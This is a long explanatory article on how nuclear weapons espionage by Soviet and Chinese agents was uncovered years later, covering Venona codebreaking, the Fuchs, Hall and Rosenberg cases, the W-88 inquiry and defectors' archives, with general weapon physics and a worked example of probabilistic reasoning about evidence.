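# How Nuclear Weapons Espionage Was Detected After the Fact

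## What was stolen, and what counts as detecting it

Nuclear weapons espionage means secretly collecting, for a foreign state, information about how to design, build and test nuclear weapons. The best-known cases involve the Soviet Union and China. During the Second World War, several people inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, passed its results to the Soviet Union. From the late 1970s, China obtained classified information about American thermonuclear warheads, though how much it obtained, and from whom, is still partly unknown. The United States learned of most of these losses years later.

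### What a weapons laboratory keeps secret

The U.S. Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, protects nuclear secrets under a special legal category called "Restricted Data." The category covers all data on the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear materials that fuel them, and the use of those materials to produce energy. The Department of Energy's *RD/FRD Indicators* (2026), a booklet for officials who review classified documents, gives examples of sensitive details, including dimensions and sketches of components, the amount of nuclear fuel, the number of detonators, and the purpose and yield (explosive power) of a test.

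Production methods matter because the fuel is hard to make. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope needed for a uranium bomb. It behaves chemically like the rest, so separating it takes an elaborate industrial plant. Plutonium has to be made in a reactor, where neutrons turn uranium-238 into plutonium that chemists then extract. A state that learns which process works, and at what temperatures and pressures, can skip much trial and error.

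Test results save effort in the same way. The United States had carried out 1,030 nuclear tests since 1945 and China 45, according to the physicist Richard Garwin in *Why China Won't Build U.S. Warheads*. Even knowing that a warhead of a certain size and shape worked helps a designer who can run only a few tests, because it shows what is achievable and which dead ends to avoid.

### How the weapons work

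In fission, a neutron splits a heavy nucleus of uranium or plutonium, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. In fusion, light nuclei join at very high temperatures. The Department of Defense's *Basic Nuclear Physics and Weapons Effects* (2020) explains that all current weapons depend on a rapidly multiplying chain reaction of fissions. The chain grows only if enough neutrons hit another nucleus before escaping through the material's surface. The smallest amount of material in which that happens is the critical mass. A designer has to keep the fuel short of that condition until the chosen moment, then push it past very quickly.

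The simplest atomic bomb uses a gun to fire one piece of uranium into another. The Manhattan Project first planned to use the same design for a plutonium bomb, but plutonium from the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, contained some plutonium-240, which often splits on its own. Neutrons from this splitting would have started the chain reaction before the pieces came together, according to the Atomic Archive's *Fat Man*, and the bomb would have wasted most of its energy.

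Implosion is quicker. High explosives surround a ball of plutonium that is just too small to sustain a chain reaction, and squeeze it to almost twice its normal density. This pushes the atoms closer together, so a neutron is more likely to hit one on its way out, and the ball becomes critical. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *"Fat Man" Atomic Bomb* describes how 32 explosive charges had to go off simultaneously in Fat Man, the bomb that the United States used on Nagasaki. Bad timing would have squashed the ball out of shape.

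A thermonuclear weapon has two stages. The primary, a fission device, sets off the secondary, which gets much of its energy from fusion. According to Garwin, the exploding primary releases most of its energy as soft X-rays, a casing briefly contains them, and their pressure and heat compress and ignite the secondary. Later warhead designers put much of their skill into making both stages small enough to fit in a slim missile nose. The most advanced American design of this kind is the W-88, the compact warhead of the Trident II submarine missile.

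Designers can measure only part of what happens in a full-scale explosion, so they rely on simulation codes, computer programs that calculate the implosion of the primary, the flow of radiation and the burning of the secondary. These calculations are approximate for a two-stage weapon, and Garwin notes that designers need real test results to set some of the numbers in them. A code tuned this way incorporates the results of many past tests, which makes it valuable to a thief. Garwin doubts that a thief could rely on it, because China would still have to test any warhead it designed with stolen codes.

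### Why copying leaves no gap

A spy usually takes a copy, so nothing goes missing. Klaus Fuchs was a physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. According to *Spies*, a page of the laboratory's history, he gave sketches of Fat Man to a courier for the Soviet Union. The drawings at Los Alamos stayed where they were, so no inventory could have revealed the theft.

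Physical objects are different because staff can notice when they are missing. In 2000, two computer hard drives with sensitive nuclear information disappeared at Los Alamos, and the Energy Secretary commissioned a review of the affair, *Science and Security*. The espionage writer David Wise reported in *Lee's Free, But Mystery Remains* (2000) that the drives then turned up behind a copying machine. A count could show that the drives were missing, but not whether anyone had copied them before they were found.

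A warhead design in a rival's hands is also weaker evidence of theft than a missing car in someone else's garage, because the physics is the same in every country and good scientists may have worked out the design themselves. Secrets of this kind are also held in more than one place. *Department of Energy, FBI, and Department of Justice Handling of the Espionage Investigation* (Senators Thompson and Lieberman, 1999) cites a finding that key technical information on the W-88 had been available at numerous government and military bodies since at least 1983.

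Because nothing is missing at home, the evidence usually has to come from elsewhere, and the main cases came to light in five ways. In the Venona programme, which ran from 1943 to 1980, American and British codebreakers partly decrypted wartime Soviet intelligence telegrams and found references to spies in the Manhattan Project, including Fuchs and the young physicist Theodore Hall. Defectors (members of a foreign service or state who change sides and bring information) and newly opened archives exposed others. Oscar Seborer's case emerged only in 2019, according to Sarah Pruitt's survey of atomic spies for History.com. China's nuclear tests of 1992 to 1996 led some American analysts to suspect that its designers had stolen American warhead secrets. In 1995 a walk-in, a person who approaches an intelligence service unasked and offers information, handed over a secret Chinese document with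 details of the W-88. Finally, searches of computer records in 1999 showed that Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, had moved large numbers of classified files to an open computer, though nobody showed that he had given them to a foreign state.

### Whether, what and who

This kind of evidence can help answer three questions: whether a secret was stolen, which secret it was, and who took it. Investigators have often treated an answer to one as an answer to the others.

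A Venona telegram could make it plain that somebody was supplying Moscow with secrets but give only a covername, the false name an intelligence service uses for a spy in its messages. Some of these people remain unidentified, according to OSTI's *The VENONA Intercepts*, an Energy Department history.

In the W-88 case, American intelligence was firm that secrets had been stolen. Its April 1999 damage assessment, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *China*, concluded that China had obtained classified nuclear weapons information "by espionage". The intelligence agencies were much less sure what China had obtained. The Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* noted that the only design data known for sure to be lost concerned the W-88 and an older warhead, the W-70, and that the agencies did not know whether China had blueprints. Investigators knew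 almost nothing about who took the information. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that in September 1999 the FBI was about to restart its search with more than 500 potential suspects. After nearly 13 hours of closed hearings on the affair, Thompson and Lieberman declined to take a position even on whether the W-88 information had been compromised.

Investigators need to know what was stolen before they can work out who took it. They draw up a list of suspects from the people who had access to the stolen information, so a wrong description of the information produces a wrong list. The Justice Department's own review found this mistake in the W-88 inquiry. Its chapter *The Predicate* recounts that a panel of weapon designers had found that the loss was limited and that the information was widely spread through the American weapons complex. Energy Department officials gave the FBI a different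 account. The FBI concentrated on Los Alamos and spent years, in the review's words, "investigating the wrong crime".

### Detection lag

Detection lag is the time from the first theft to the first sound evidence that a theft took place. The time investigators then take to identify a person counts separately. The Energy Department's inquiry put the loss of the W-88 information between 1984 and 1988, and the Chinese document surfaced in 1995, so the lag was seven to eleven years. Investigators still had not identified a culprit when Wise wrote in September 2000.

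The lag is sometimes shorter. The U.S. government learned of a late-1970s theft of W-70 design information several months after it happened, according to *PRC Theft of U.S. Thermonuclear Warhead Design Information*, a chapter in the 1999 report on China by a House select committee under Christopher Cox.

A long lag can mean that there was no signal, so nothing within the owner's reach would have revealed the theft. It can also mean that a signal existed but sat unused in a filing cabinet or a computer log. An agency without a signal needs a new source of information, while an agency with an unused one needs to read what it already has. Some cases are hard to classify. The United States held copies of the Soviet telegrams from the start, but nobody could read any part of them until 1946, so the years before 1946 are probably best counted as time without a signal.

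Lee's file transfers are an easier case. The FBI could have searched his computer files at any point from 1996 to 1998, and perhaps earlier, according to the opening chapter of the Justice Department review (Attorney General's Review Team, *Introduction, Executive Summary, Mission Statement, Methodology, and Acknowledgments*). It did not, so the transfers went unrecognised for years after they should have been found. The Cox committee also found no procedures at the laboratories that would prevent or detect the movement of classified files to the unclassified parts of their computer systems.

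An unused signal can also prolong the search for the person responsible after a theft has been discovered. In September 1995, the weapon designers wrote up their conclusions about the W-88 in two pages, which never reached the FBI. *The Predicate* concludes that the inquiry that began in 1999 should have begun in 1995.

### How far a piece of evidence should move a judgement

Whether evidence of theft is sound depends on a comparison. A rival's new warhead may be just what one would expect after a theft, but that means little if one would expect much the same without a theft. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if theft happened than if it did not:

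likelihood ratio = P(evidence | theft) ÷ P(evidence | no theft)

To use the ratio, an analyst turns the earlier judgement into odds and multiplies them by the ratio. Suppose the analyst starts with a 20 per cent chance that a rival stole a warhead design, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rival then tests a small, powerful warhead. If it had stolen the design, the chance of such a test would be, say, 90 per cent. If it had not, the chance might still be 75 per cent, because it has able physicists and new missiles to arm. The ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.75, or 1.2. The odds therefore rise from 0.25 to 0.30, which raises the probability of theft only from 20 per cent to about 23.

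Now suppose a document from the rival's programme surfaces, containing a secret measurement of the warhead and a small error that also appears in one of the owner's own papers. Such documents rarely surface even after a theft, so we can put the chance at 3 per cent. Without a theft, the rival's scientists would have had to arrive at the same measurement and make the same mistake by accident, and 1 in 10,000 is a generous estimate of that chance. The ratio of the two chances is 300, so the odds of theft rise from 0.25 to 75, a probability of almost 99 per cent. The document was unlikely to surface with or without a theft, but only the ratio determines how far the odds move.

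The figures are invented, but the copied error is real. Wise reported that the 1995 Chinese document gave a slightly wrong length for the capsule containing the W-88 warhead, and that investigators found the same mistake in a US Navy document from the early 1980s.

The "no theft" side of the comparison has to cover every innocent explanation, including the rival's own research, published papers, and help from a third country. Even an exact measurement doesn't prove theft if it has already appeared in a journal, and Garwin notes that a great deal of unclassified information about the W-88 was available.

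Finding no trace of a theft is also evidence that none happened, but it is weak evidence when the thief would only have copied the information. If only one such theft in ten leaves any trace within five years, then five years without a trace are 90 per cent probable after a theft and close to certain without one. The ratio of these probabilities is about 0.9, so an analyst who began with a 20 per cent suspicion of theft should lower it only to about 18 per cent. For a physical object, the evidence can be much stronger. If a stocktaking would catch a missing hard drive 19 times out of 20, a clean count has a ratio of about 0.05 and lowers a 20 per cent suspicion that someone took the drive to about 1 per cent.

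Evidence can also be strong on one question and useless on another. The copied error was powerful evidence that information had come from an American document, and it even suggested which document, but it did very little to show who had passed it on. Several dozen copies turned up at Los Alamos, and others had gone to the Pentagon, elsewhere in the Energy Department and probably to Lockheed, the contractor that assembled the W-88. The error would be there whichever copy had leaked, so the likelihood ratio between a reader at Los Alamos and a reader in the Pentagon is about 1. To identify a person, investigators need a detail that fits that person and few others. One Soviet telegram gave the first name of a spy's wife as Ethel, which helped identify the spy as Julius Rosenberg.

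## Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall: identified from decrypted Soviet telegrams

Soviet intelligence officers in wartime America sent their urgent reports to Moscow in enciphered telegrams through commercial telegraph companies. The US government had been collecting copies of Soviet telegrams since 1939, and the Army's codebreakers accumulated thousands of them, including reports about Fuchs and Hall.

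The Army began to study these telegrams on 1 February 1943. In *Venona*, their 1999 book on the programme, the historians Haynes and Klehr trace the decision to Colonel Carter Clarke of military intelligence, who had heard rumours of secret peace talks between Stalin and Hitler and wanted to know what Soviet diplomats were telling Moscow. The war was over before anyone could read a message. The Army had not been looking for spies, but many of the supposed diplomats turned out to be officers of the KGB, the Soviet civilian intelligence service (it had other names at the time).

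### The codebook and the one-time pad

Soviet code clerks encrypted each message in two steps. Cecil Phillips, who worked on the telegrams at Arlington Hall, the Army's codebreaking centre in Virginia, explains the procedure in an essay in *Venona*, a collection edited by Benson and Warner (1996). The clerk first used a codebook to replace each word or common phrase with a number. He then added random digits, called the key, from a booklet called a one-time pad. The recipient subtracted the same digits using a matching pad. Each page of a pad held 60 groups of five digits, and clerks were supposed to use it for only one message.

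The clerk added digit by digit, without carrying. Suppose the code group is 28471 and the key is 61530. (Real KGB code groups had four digits, but five make the sum easier to follow.) The first three pairs of digits add up to 8, 9 and 9. The fourth pair, 7 and 3, adds up to 10, but the clerk writes only the 0. The last pair adds up to 1, so the telegram contains 89901.

An eavesdropper who sees 89901 learns nothing about the code group. It could be 28471 encrypted with the key 61530, or 40952 encrypted with the key 49059. Every possible code group has a key that would produce 89901, and if the key is random, all of them are equally likely, so more effort or a faster computer would not help.

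The protection disappears when a second message uses the same key. Say the second code group is 40952:

First message: 28471 + 61530 = 89901

Second message: 40952 + 61530 = 01482

First minus second: 89901 − 01482 = 88529

The subtraction also goes digit by digit, without borrowing, so 0 − 8 gives 2. Subtracting 40952 from 28471 in the same way gives 88529 as well. The key has vanished, because it was in both messages and cancels out:

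(code group 1 + key) − (code group 2 + key) = code group 1 − code group 2

The analyst now has the difference between two code groups but doesn't know either group. Code groups, unlike keys, follow patterns, because some words are very common and many messages open or close in the same way. If the analyst guesses that the second group is 40952, adding it to 88529 gives 28471 for the first. If 28471 is also a common group, and the next few guesses also produce common groups, the analyst is probably right. Subtracting 40952 from 01482 then gives the key, 61530.

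### How the pages came to repeat

According to Phillips, the KGB's cryptographic centre printed duplicate copies of more than 35,000 pages of key in early 1942, a time of great strain on the Soviet government, and bound them into separate pads. The duplication was therefore not due to laziness among the clerks in New York. Nobody outside knows why the centre did it. The copies often had different page numbers and went to different users, so a KGB officer reporting on a spy could use the same key as a trade official reporting on a shipment of American aid.

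Richard Hallock, an archaeologist in peacetime, found the first signs of duplication in the trade messages in autumn 1943. In spring 1944 a White House aide, Lauchlin Currie, apparently told Soviet contacts that the Americans were about to break a Soviet code. On 1 May the KGB changed the indicator its clerks used to show where in the pad a message began. Benson and Warner think the change may have been cosmetic, meant to satisfy worried superiors, but it made the codebreakers' work easier. Phillips solved the new indicator that November, and his colleagues then found hundreds of KGB pages whose key matched key in the trade messages.

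Removing the key still left a string of code numbers. Meredith Gardner, a linguist at Arlington Hall, had no copy of the codebook and had to work out what each number meant from how it was used. Late in 1946 he solved the codebook's "spell table", which clerks used to encode English letters, and names began to appear. On 20 December he read part of a two-year-old message that listed the leading scientists of the Manhattan Project.

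The Army had a Soviet codebook by then but did not know what it was for. Soviet officials had tried to burn it in 1941 at their consulate in Petsamo, Finland, and an American team found a photocopy in a German castle in 1945. According to the National Security Agency's history of the programme, the codebook belonged to the system that the KGB used until 1943 or early 1944, and nobody could link the codebook to that system until analysts broke the system's key in the 1950s. Gardner read the later messages, including the ones about Fuchs, without the codebook.

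### How much of the traffic was readable

Codebreakers could read only messages whose key appeared somewhere else, and the duplicate pages were unevenly spread over time. The National Security Agency gives these shares for KGB telegrams to Moscow:

| Sent from | Year | Share readable |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 1942 | 1.8% (23 of nearly 1,300) |
| New York | 1943 | 15% (over 200 of about 1,300) |
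| New York | 1944 | 49% |
| Washington | 1945 | 1.5% (36 messages) |

Few duplicate pages were in use in 1942, and most were gone by the end of 1944. The older codebook was also harder to reconstruct.

A spy's chance of appearing in a readable message therefore depended heavily on the year. If ten telegrams in a year mentioned him, each with the same independent chance of being readable, the probability that codebreakers could read at least one would be about 17 per cent at the 1942 rate and over 99 per cent at the 1944 rate. Real messages were less independent than this, since the readable Washington ones all came from March and June 1945. Even so, absence from Venona is very weak evidence that someone did not spy in 1942. Fuchs and Hall were more exposed because they were active in 1944.

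Even readable messages had gaps. Translators marked a passage "unrecovered" if they might still solve it with more material, and "unrecoverable" if its key had never been duplicated. The telegrams also only summarized the spying. Stolen documents went to Moscow by courier, so a message might record that a report had arrived without describing its contents.

The telegrams also used covernames. KAPITAN was plainly President Roosevelt, ENORMOZ was the Manhattan Project, and Camp 2 was Los Alamos, but most agents were harder to identify. From October 1948, FBI agent Robert Lamphere searched for people whose jobs, families and travels matched the details in Gardner's translations, and he brought back facts that helped Gardner fill gaps in the text. Even so, of the 349 people in the United States whom Haynes and Klehr count in the messages as having covert ties to Soviet intelligence, investigators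 identified fewer than half.

### Earlier leads on Fuchs

Fuchs joined the German Communist Party as a student because he thought it was the only party willing to stand up to the Nazis. He fled to Britain in 1933. In May 1941 Rudolf Peierls, another refugee physicist, hired him in Birmingham to work on the theory of an atomic bomb. De Jong (2024), in a review of Frank Close's book *Trinity*, dates Fuchs's approach to Soviet intelligence to that August. The National Archives' catalogue entry for his prosecution file, *Emil Julius Klaus FUCHS*, gives 1942. The earlier date is better supported, because a telegram of 10 August 1941 from the London office of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, mentions contact with Fuchs and early work on the bomb. Codebreakers did not read GRU traffic until the 1950s, so this telegram played no part in catching him.

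MI5, the British security service, had reason to look at Fuchs long before the telegrams were decrypted. In a lecture, the physicist Close (2020) described the first item in MI5's 25 volumes on him, a 1934 letter reporting that the German police knew him to be a Communist. MI5 distrusted the letter because it came from the Gestapo. It set the letter aside when Fuchs joined Peierls, when he went to America, when he moved to Los Alamos, and when he took a senior post at Harwell, the British atomic laboratory.

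An internal FBI summary of the case lists three more leads that the Bureau passed to the British in September 1949. Fuchs's name was in a notebook belonging to Israel Halperin, a Canadian mathematician investigated after the Soviet cipher clerk Igor Gouzenko defected, and in a captured German list of Communists and Soviet agents. Fuchs also had a sister in Massachusetts, Kristel Heineman, whose husband had belonged to the Communist Party. The summary does not explain why the FBI itself had done so little with this information.

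The police letter alone was weak evidence of spying, since many refugees from Hitler had been Communists and hardly any of them were passing on bomb designs. But it was a good reason to look more closely at Fuchs before giving him access to the bomb. At least one MI5 officer, Michael Serpell, pointed out in 1946 that Fuchs's quiet life did not make him any safer. In January 1947 MI5 arranged to open the post of both Fuchs and Peierls, according to Dombey (2010), in a review of *Atomic: The First War of Physics*. This didn't expose Fuchs either, because he handed over his secrets in person and his post could at most have revealed arrangements for a meeting.

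In the Peierls papers, Close found a letter of 8 July 1943 in which Peierls told a colleague that Fuchs was on holiday that week. Soviet records show that Fuchs's information went to Moscow on 12 July, after he met his courier Ursula Kuczynski, known as Sonya. Without the Soviet date, the holiday would not have looked suspicious.

The Americans relied on MI5. General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, accepted a British assurance that all the visiting scientists had been cleared. Under a wartime agreement, the FBI investigated people on the project only when the Army asked, and the Army never asked about Fuchs. In 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission cleared him for another visit, again without an FBI check. The FBI wrote its summary of these events partly to show that Fuchs was not its failure, but the Commission confirmed in 1950 that its policy was to accept British and Canadian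 clearances. Both the Manhattan Project and the Commission had cleared Fuchs based on a British judgement that set aside the German police report.

### REST and CHARLES

The telegrams referred to an agent called REST, whom the KGB renamed CHARLES in October 1944. He was evidently a scientist who knew a great deal about the bomb. In a telegram of 10 April 1945, Moscow called his information "of great value" and mentioned the mass of nuclear explosive, implosion, and an electromagnetic method of separating uranium.

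Peierls was one of the few people who knew about all of these subjects. He and Otto Frisch had shown in 1940 that a bomb was possible, and he had written about separating uranium and led a group working on implosion at Los Alamos. He also had a Russian wife. The April telegram fitted him about as well as it fitted Fuchs, so it gave little reason to suspect one more than the other.

Other telegrams gave details that had nothing to do with how much physics a man knew. Dombey sets out the two that mattered most:

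- A telegram of 15 June 1944 recorded that REST had supplied a report called MSN-12. British scientists in New York wrote the MSN reports, and the author of number 12 was Fuchs.
- A telegram of 16 November 1944 described a courier's visit to the sister of CHARLES. CHARLES was at Camp 2, and had flown to Chicago and telephoned her from there. Fuchs had made an official trip to Chicago in late 1944, while Peierls stayed at Los Alamos.

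The report alone might have misled investigators, because a colleague could have passed on a paper that Fuchs had written. The sister and the journey made this less likely, because another spy would have needed access to Fuchs's work, a sister in America and a reason to be in Chicago at the right time.

The FBI showed British officials the material on REST in April 1949. On 29 August it received a copy of MSN-12 from the Atomic Energy Commission, with "K. Fuchs" as the author, and by its own account identified him then. Close, however, argues that the vital decryption, in August 1949, was mainly the work of GCHQ, the British codebreaking agency, and that historians had wrongly credited the Americans for 60 years. In his lecture he referred his audience to *Trinity* for the evidence.

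These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Close is writing about who made the telegrams readable and the FBI about who found the report that one of them mentioned. GCHQ might have supplied the decisive text and the FBI the matching document. It is also hard to divide credit for the decryption between the two countries because, according to the National Security Agency, British analysts had been working full time at Arlington Hall since 1948. Both sides had possible motives for emphasizing their own role. The FBI had spent much of 1950 quarrelling with MI5 over Fuchs, and British officials had told an FBI agent that the bureau's role in the identification embarrassed them.

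Codebreakers decrypted the messages about REST and CHARLES, Fuchs's covernames, between 1947 and 1949. His spying, counted from August 1941, had therefore gone undetected for six to eight years. Once codebreakers had recovered details as specific as the paper number MSN-12, identifying him took months.

### The confession

MI5 now knew who Fuchs was but had almost nothing to use against him in court. It tapped his and Peierls's telephones and opened their post. According to the National Archives' catalogue, the investigation of Fuchs "produced no evidence of his espionage". By its account, he had stopped meeting his Soviet contacts in 1949, which would have left little for MI5 to find.

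With no other option left, MI5 interrogator William Skardon confronted Fuchs in December 1949, and Fuchs confessed over the interviews that followed. Police arrested him on 2 February 1950. The prosecution relied entirely on his confession. On 1 March a judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison, according to *What's the Context?* (2020), by British government historians.

The case against Fuchs could easily have failed, because English courts could reject a confession if the suspect had been led to expect something in return, and MI5 worried about this. CERN Courier's *To Russia with love* (2020), another review of *Trinity*, says Close is keenly interested in whether Fuchs talked because he thought he might be forgiven and allowed to carry on working. De Jong reports Close's view that if Fuchs had said nothing, he would probably have spent the rest of his life as a respected British scientist.

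### From Fuchs to Gold, Greenglass and Rosenberg

The FBI wanted to find the American courier whom Fuchs knew only as "Raymond". It sent an agent to London within two days of Fuchs's arrest, but MI5 would not let him see Fuchs. Sir Percy Sillitoe, the head of MI5, explained that outsiders could not question a prisoner awaiting trial unless the prisoner asked for it, and that Fuchs had 21 days to appeal after his conviction. Sillitoe also feared that a new interrogator might spoil Skardon's relationship with Fuchs. The FBI complained that the delay had "seriously impaired" its search.

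The search for Raymond was difficult. Fuchs had said that Raymond knew some chemistry, but Lamphere later recalled that New York had at least 50,000 chemists. He said in an interview quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* that the description seemed to fit about two million American men. The FBI settled on a Philadelphia chemist, Harry Gold. Lamphere finally reached Fuchs in May 1950 and showed him photographs. On 22 May Fuchs identified Gold as Raymond, and Gold also confessed.

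Lamphere had suspected in February that an agent called CALIBRE was an enlisted man at Los Alamos. Gold's information and further work on the telegrams later led investigators to David Greenglass, a soldier who worked there as a machinist. Greenglass confessed on 15 June and named his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg.

Rosenberg appeared in the telegrams as ANTENNA and later as LIBERAL. In the summer of 1947, Gardner reported that LIBERAL's wife was called Ethel, was 29 and had been married for about five years. The FBI did not match these details to the Rosenbergs until June 1950, after Greenglass had given them the name Rosenberg.

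In 1948 Gardner translated a telegram of 5 May 1944 as a description of ANTENNA, but he couldn't yet read its first 24 code groups. When codebreakers recovered those groups, they found that the telegram was ANTENNA's description of Al Sarant, a friend he wanted to recruit. The corrected translation came out on 27 June 1950. Anyone who had used the 1948 version to search for ANTENNA would have been looking for a man like Sarant.

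Investigators used the decrypted telegrams to find their first leads and to check what suspects told them. Each confession then supplied the next name and gave prosecutors evidence that they could use in public. Gold and Greenglass went to prison, and the government executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in 1953.

### Theodore Hall

The telegrams identified Hall much more directly than Fuchs. On 12 November 1944 the KGB in New York reported that an agent called BEK had visited "Theodore Hall", aged 19, a furrier's son and Harvard graduate who led a group at Camp 2. Hall had given BEK a report on the camp and named the main people working on the bomb. Hall didn't have a covername yet, so the KGB used his real name. It later called him MLAD, Russian for "youngster".

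Gardner translated the message in 1949 or 1950, five or six years after Hall handed over his report. Investigators did not need a long search through travel records and authors' names to identify him. FBI agents questioned Hall in 1951, but he did not confess, and the government never charged him.

The telegram was strong evidence that Hall had spied, but prosecutors had several reasons not to use it. Showing it to a jury would have revealed that the United States could read KGB messages. Dombey adds that neither English nor American courts would have admitted such evidence. A defence lawyer could also have objected that the telegram was one Soviet officer's report to another, and that nobody could cross-examine either officer about whether it was true.

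Prosecutors could build a case without the decrypted telegrams if a spy was still active. The first person the FBI arrested on a Venona lead was Judith Coplon, an analyst at the Justice Department. The FBI passed documents through her office as bait and arrested her in March 1949, when she was with a KGB officer and had the documents in her purse. At her trial, FBI agent Robert Lamphere had to attribute the original suspicion to a reliable "confidential informant", and an appeal court later overturned both of her convictions. In Hall's case, the FBI had neither a new theft nor an accomplice willing to testify.

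Haynes and Klehr consider Hall a far more valuable source than Greenglass. Gold led the FBI to Greenglass, who confessed and went to prison. Hall moved to England and worked in biophysics at Cambridge. The public learned of the telegram naming him only in July 1995, when the US government released its first 49 Venona translations, all on atomic spying. Hall died in 1999.

MI5 concluded that there was no substantial doubt about Peierls's loyalty and closed his file in 1953. In 1957, however, American officials told Britain not to show him any more American secrets, and he gave up his consultancy at Harwell. Suspicion returned in 1999, when an article in *The Spectator* linked him to a then unidentified atomic spy codenamed FOGEL and later PERS. Dombey and a colleague pointed out that FOGEL's material seemed to concern the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, not Los Alamos, and that nothing in the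 telegrams connected FOGEL with the British scientists. Notes from KGB files later named someone else as the spy.

### Who knew about Venona

The KGB learned about the programme while it was still producing its best results. William Weisband, a Russian-speaking language adviser at Arlington Hall, had been a Soviet agent since the 1930s and had access to all the work there on Soviet messages. Gardner remembered Weisband watching him extract the list of atomic scientists in 1946. Benson and Warner think Weisband could have told Moscow by 1947 that the Americans were reading KGB telegrams.

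Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer and Soviet agent, could supply much more detail. He arrived in Washington as a liaison officer in autumn 1949 and began receiving translations as part of his job. Notes from a KGB file suggest that by late September he knew investigators had identified CHARLES as Fuchs. In October, according to several accounts, Moscow began warning American agents who had dealt with Fuchs that they might have to flee through Mexico. Two of Moscow's couriers, Morris and Lona Cohen, escaped.

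Moscow could change its methods and warn its people, but it couldn't take back the telegrams the United States already had. Venona eventually exposed Weisband as well. One covername led to Jones Orin York, an aircraft worker who told the FBI in April 1950 that Weisband had once been his handler. Weisband denied it. The government never tried him for espionage, but he served a year in prison for failing to appear before a grand jury.

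The CIA did not become an active partner in the decryption programme until 1952, and President Truman may never have known about it. Haynes and Klehr think that General Omar Bradley, the Army chief of staff, probably decided not to tell him for fear of leaks from the White House. Benson and Warner are less certain, and allow that Truman may have heard about the programme without understanding what it meant. Either way, he continued to dismiss accusations of Soviet espionage as Republican politics while American codebreakers had evidence that some of them were true.

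Benson and Warner defend the secrecy as "not illogical" at the time. The United States was at war in Korea and feared a war with the Soviet Union, and military leaders wanted to keep any advantage in codebreaking, even one that Moscow already knew about. This argument had some merit in 1949, when officials did not yet know about Weisband or Philby. The benefit of keeping the wartime telegrams secret for another four decades is much harder to see, especially after the government closed the programme in 1980.

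Because the telegrams were secret, the public had to judge the Rosenberg case largely on the word of confessed spies, and people argued for 40 years about whether the couple were innocent. Haynes and Klehr believe the messages would have confirmed that both were guilty but shown that Ethel was a minor figure. They also think Julius might have escaped execution if the court had known that Greenglass was one of several atomic spies, and among the least important. Nobody can know what a judge in 1951 would have done with that information, but the government knew about Hall when it asked for the death penalty, and the court did not.

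## Spies revealed by defectors and opened archives, 1945 to 2019

Many Soviet agents were unnamed in the decrypted telegrams, and others did not appear in them at all. Five more atomic spies became known mainly because someone carried secret papers or notes out of a Soviet office, or because a government eventually released information it had withheld.

| Spy | Atomic spying | What exposed them | Authorities knew | Public knew |
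|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Nunn May | 1945, possibly earlier | Papers taken by a Soviet cipher clerk | September 1945 | Early 1946 |
| Melita Norwood | 1940s, in a career that ran from the 1930s to about 1972 | A KGB archivist's notes | 1965, confirmed 1992 | 1999 |
| George Koval | 1944 to 1946 | A Russian state honour | 1950s | 2007 |
| Russell McNutt | From 1944 | A former KGB officer's notes | No known date before the notes surfaced | 2009 |
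| Oscar Seborer | 1944 to 1946, possibly from 1943 | An FBI informant's reports and the same officer's notes | 1955 | 2019 |

Only Nunn May went to prison.

### Gouzenko and Nunn May

Igor Gouzenko was a cipher clerk for the GRU at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa. On 5 September 1945, facing a recall to Moscow, he walked out with more than 100 documents. A newspaper and the Justice Ministry turned him away. Canadian police took him in only after Soviet officials broke into his flat.

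Some of the papers concerned an agent called ALEK, a scientist who had handed over samples of uranium and would soon leave Canada for a post at King's College London. The description matched Alan Nunn May, a British physicist at the atomic laboratory in Montreal. The GRU had also set dates for him to meet a new contact outside the British Museum that October. MI5 watched the meeting place, but Nunn May never came. When a detective questioned him in February 1946, he admitted supplying the uranium and a report. In May, a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison.

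The Nunn May case moved quickly because Gouzenko handled the GRU's messages himself and defected while the operation was still running. He also brought original papers, so investigators did not have to depend on his memory. If Nunn May's spying began in 1945, it was detected within months.

May's spying may have begun earlier. In *Yellow Notebook No.1*, Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer who took notes from its files in the 1990s, copied a complaint dated 11 August 1943 by Pavel Fitin, the head of Soviet foreign intelligence. According to Vassiliev's notes, Fitin objected that the KGB and the GRU were pursuing the same scientists, and he named May among those in London. Fitin was writing about people the two services had "cultivated and recruited", so the note does not show that May had handed anything over by then. If he had, at least two years passed before he was detected.

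### Mitrokhin and Norwood

Vasili Mitrokhin, an archivist at KGB headquarters, secretly made notes on the files he handled between 1972 and 1984. The Independent's *Espionage* describes how he carried the notes out in his shoes or coat and buried them in a milk churn under the floor of his country house. After he retired, he typed most of them up in ten volumes and destroyed the handwritten originals, according to Haynes and Klehr (2009), in *Alexander Vassiliev's Notebooks*.

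After the Soviet Union collapsed, he took his material to the CIA in Latvia. The agency turned him down because it thought the notes might be fakes, according to EncycloSearch, an online encyclopedia. MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, accepted him and brought him to Britain in 1992.

One of the agents in Mitrokhin's notes was HOLA, Melita Norwood, a secretary at a metals research association that did work for the British atomic bomb programme. The Home Secretary, Jack Straw, told Parliament in October 1999 that MI5's knowledge of her spanned half a century (Hansard, 1999). In 1965 MI5 had concluded that she spied in the 1940s, but it had no evidence it could use in court, and it chose not to question her for fear of showing what it knew. Mitrokhin's notes confirmed this conclusion 27 years later. The detection lag for her atomic spying was about 20 years, and the public learned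 of it 34 years after that.

Even then, the book based on Mitrokhin's notes was going to identify Norwood only by covername, according to the Conservative MP Lewis in *Security and Intelligence Services*, but a BBC journalist, David Rose, worked out who she was. Norwood, then 87, was not prosecuted. She told reporters that she had acted "to help prevent the defeat of a new system" and that she regretted nothing, The Independent reported.

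### Koval's medal

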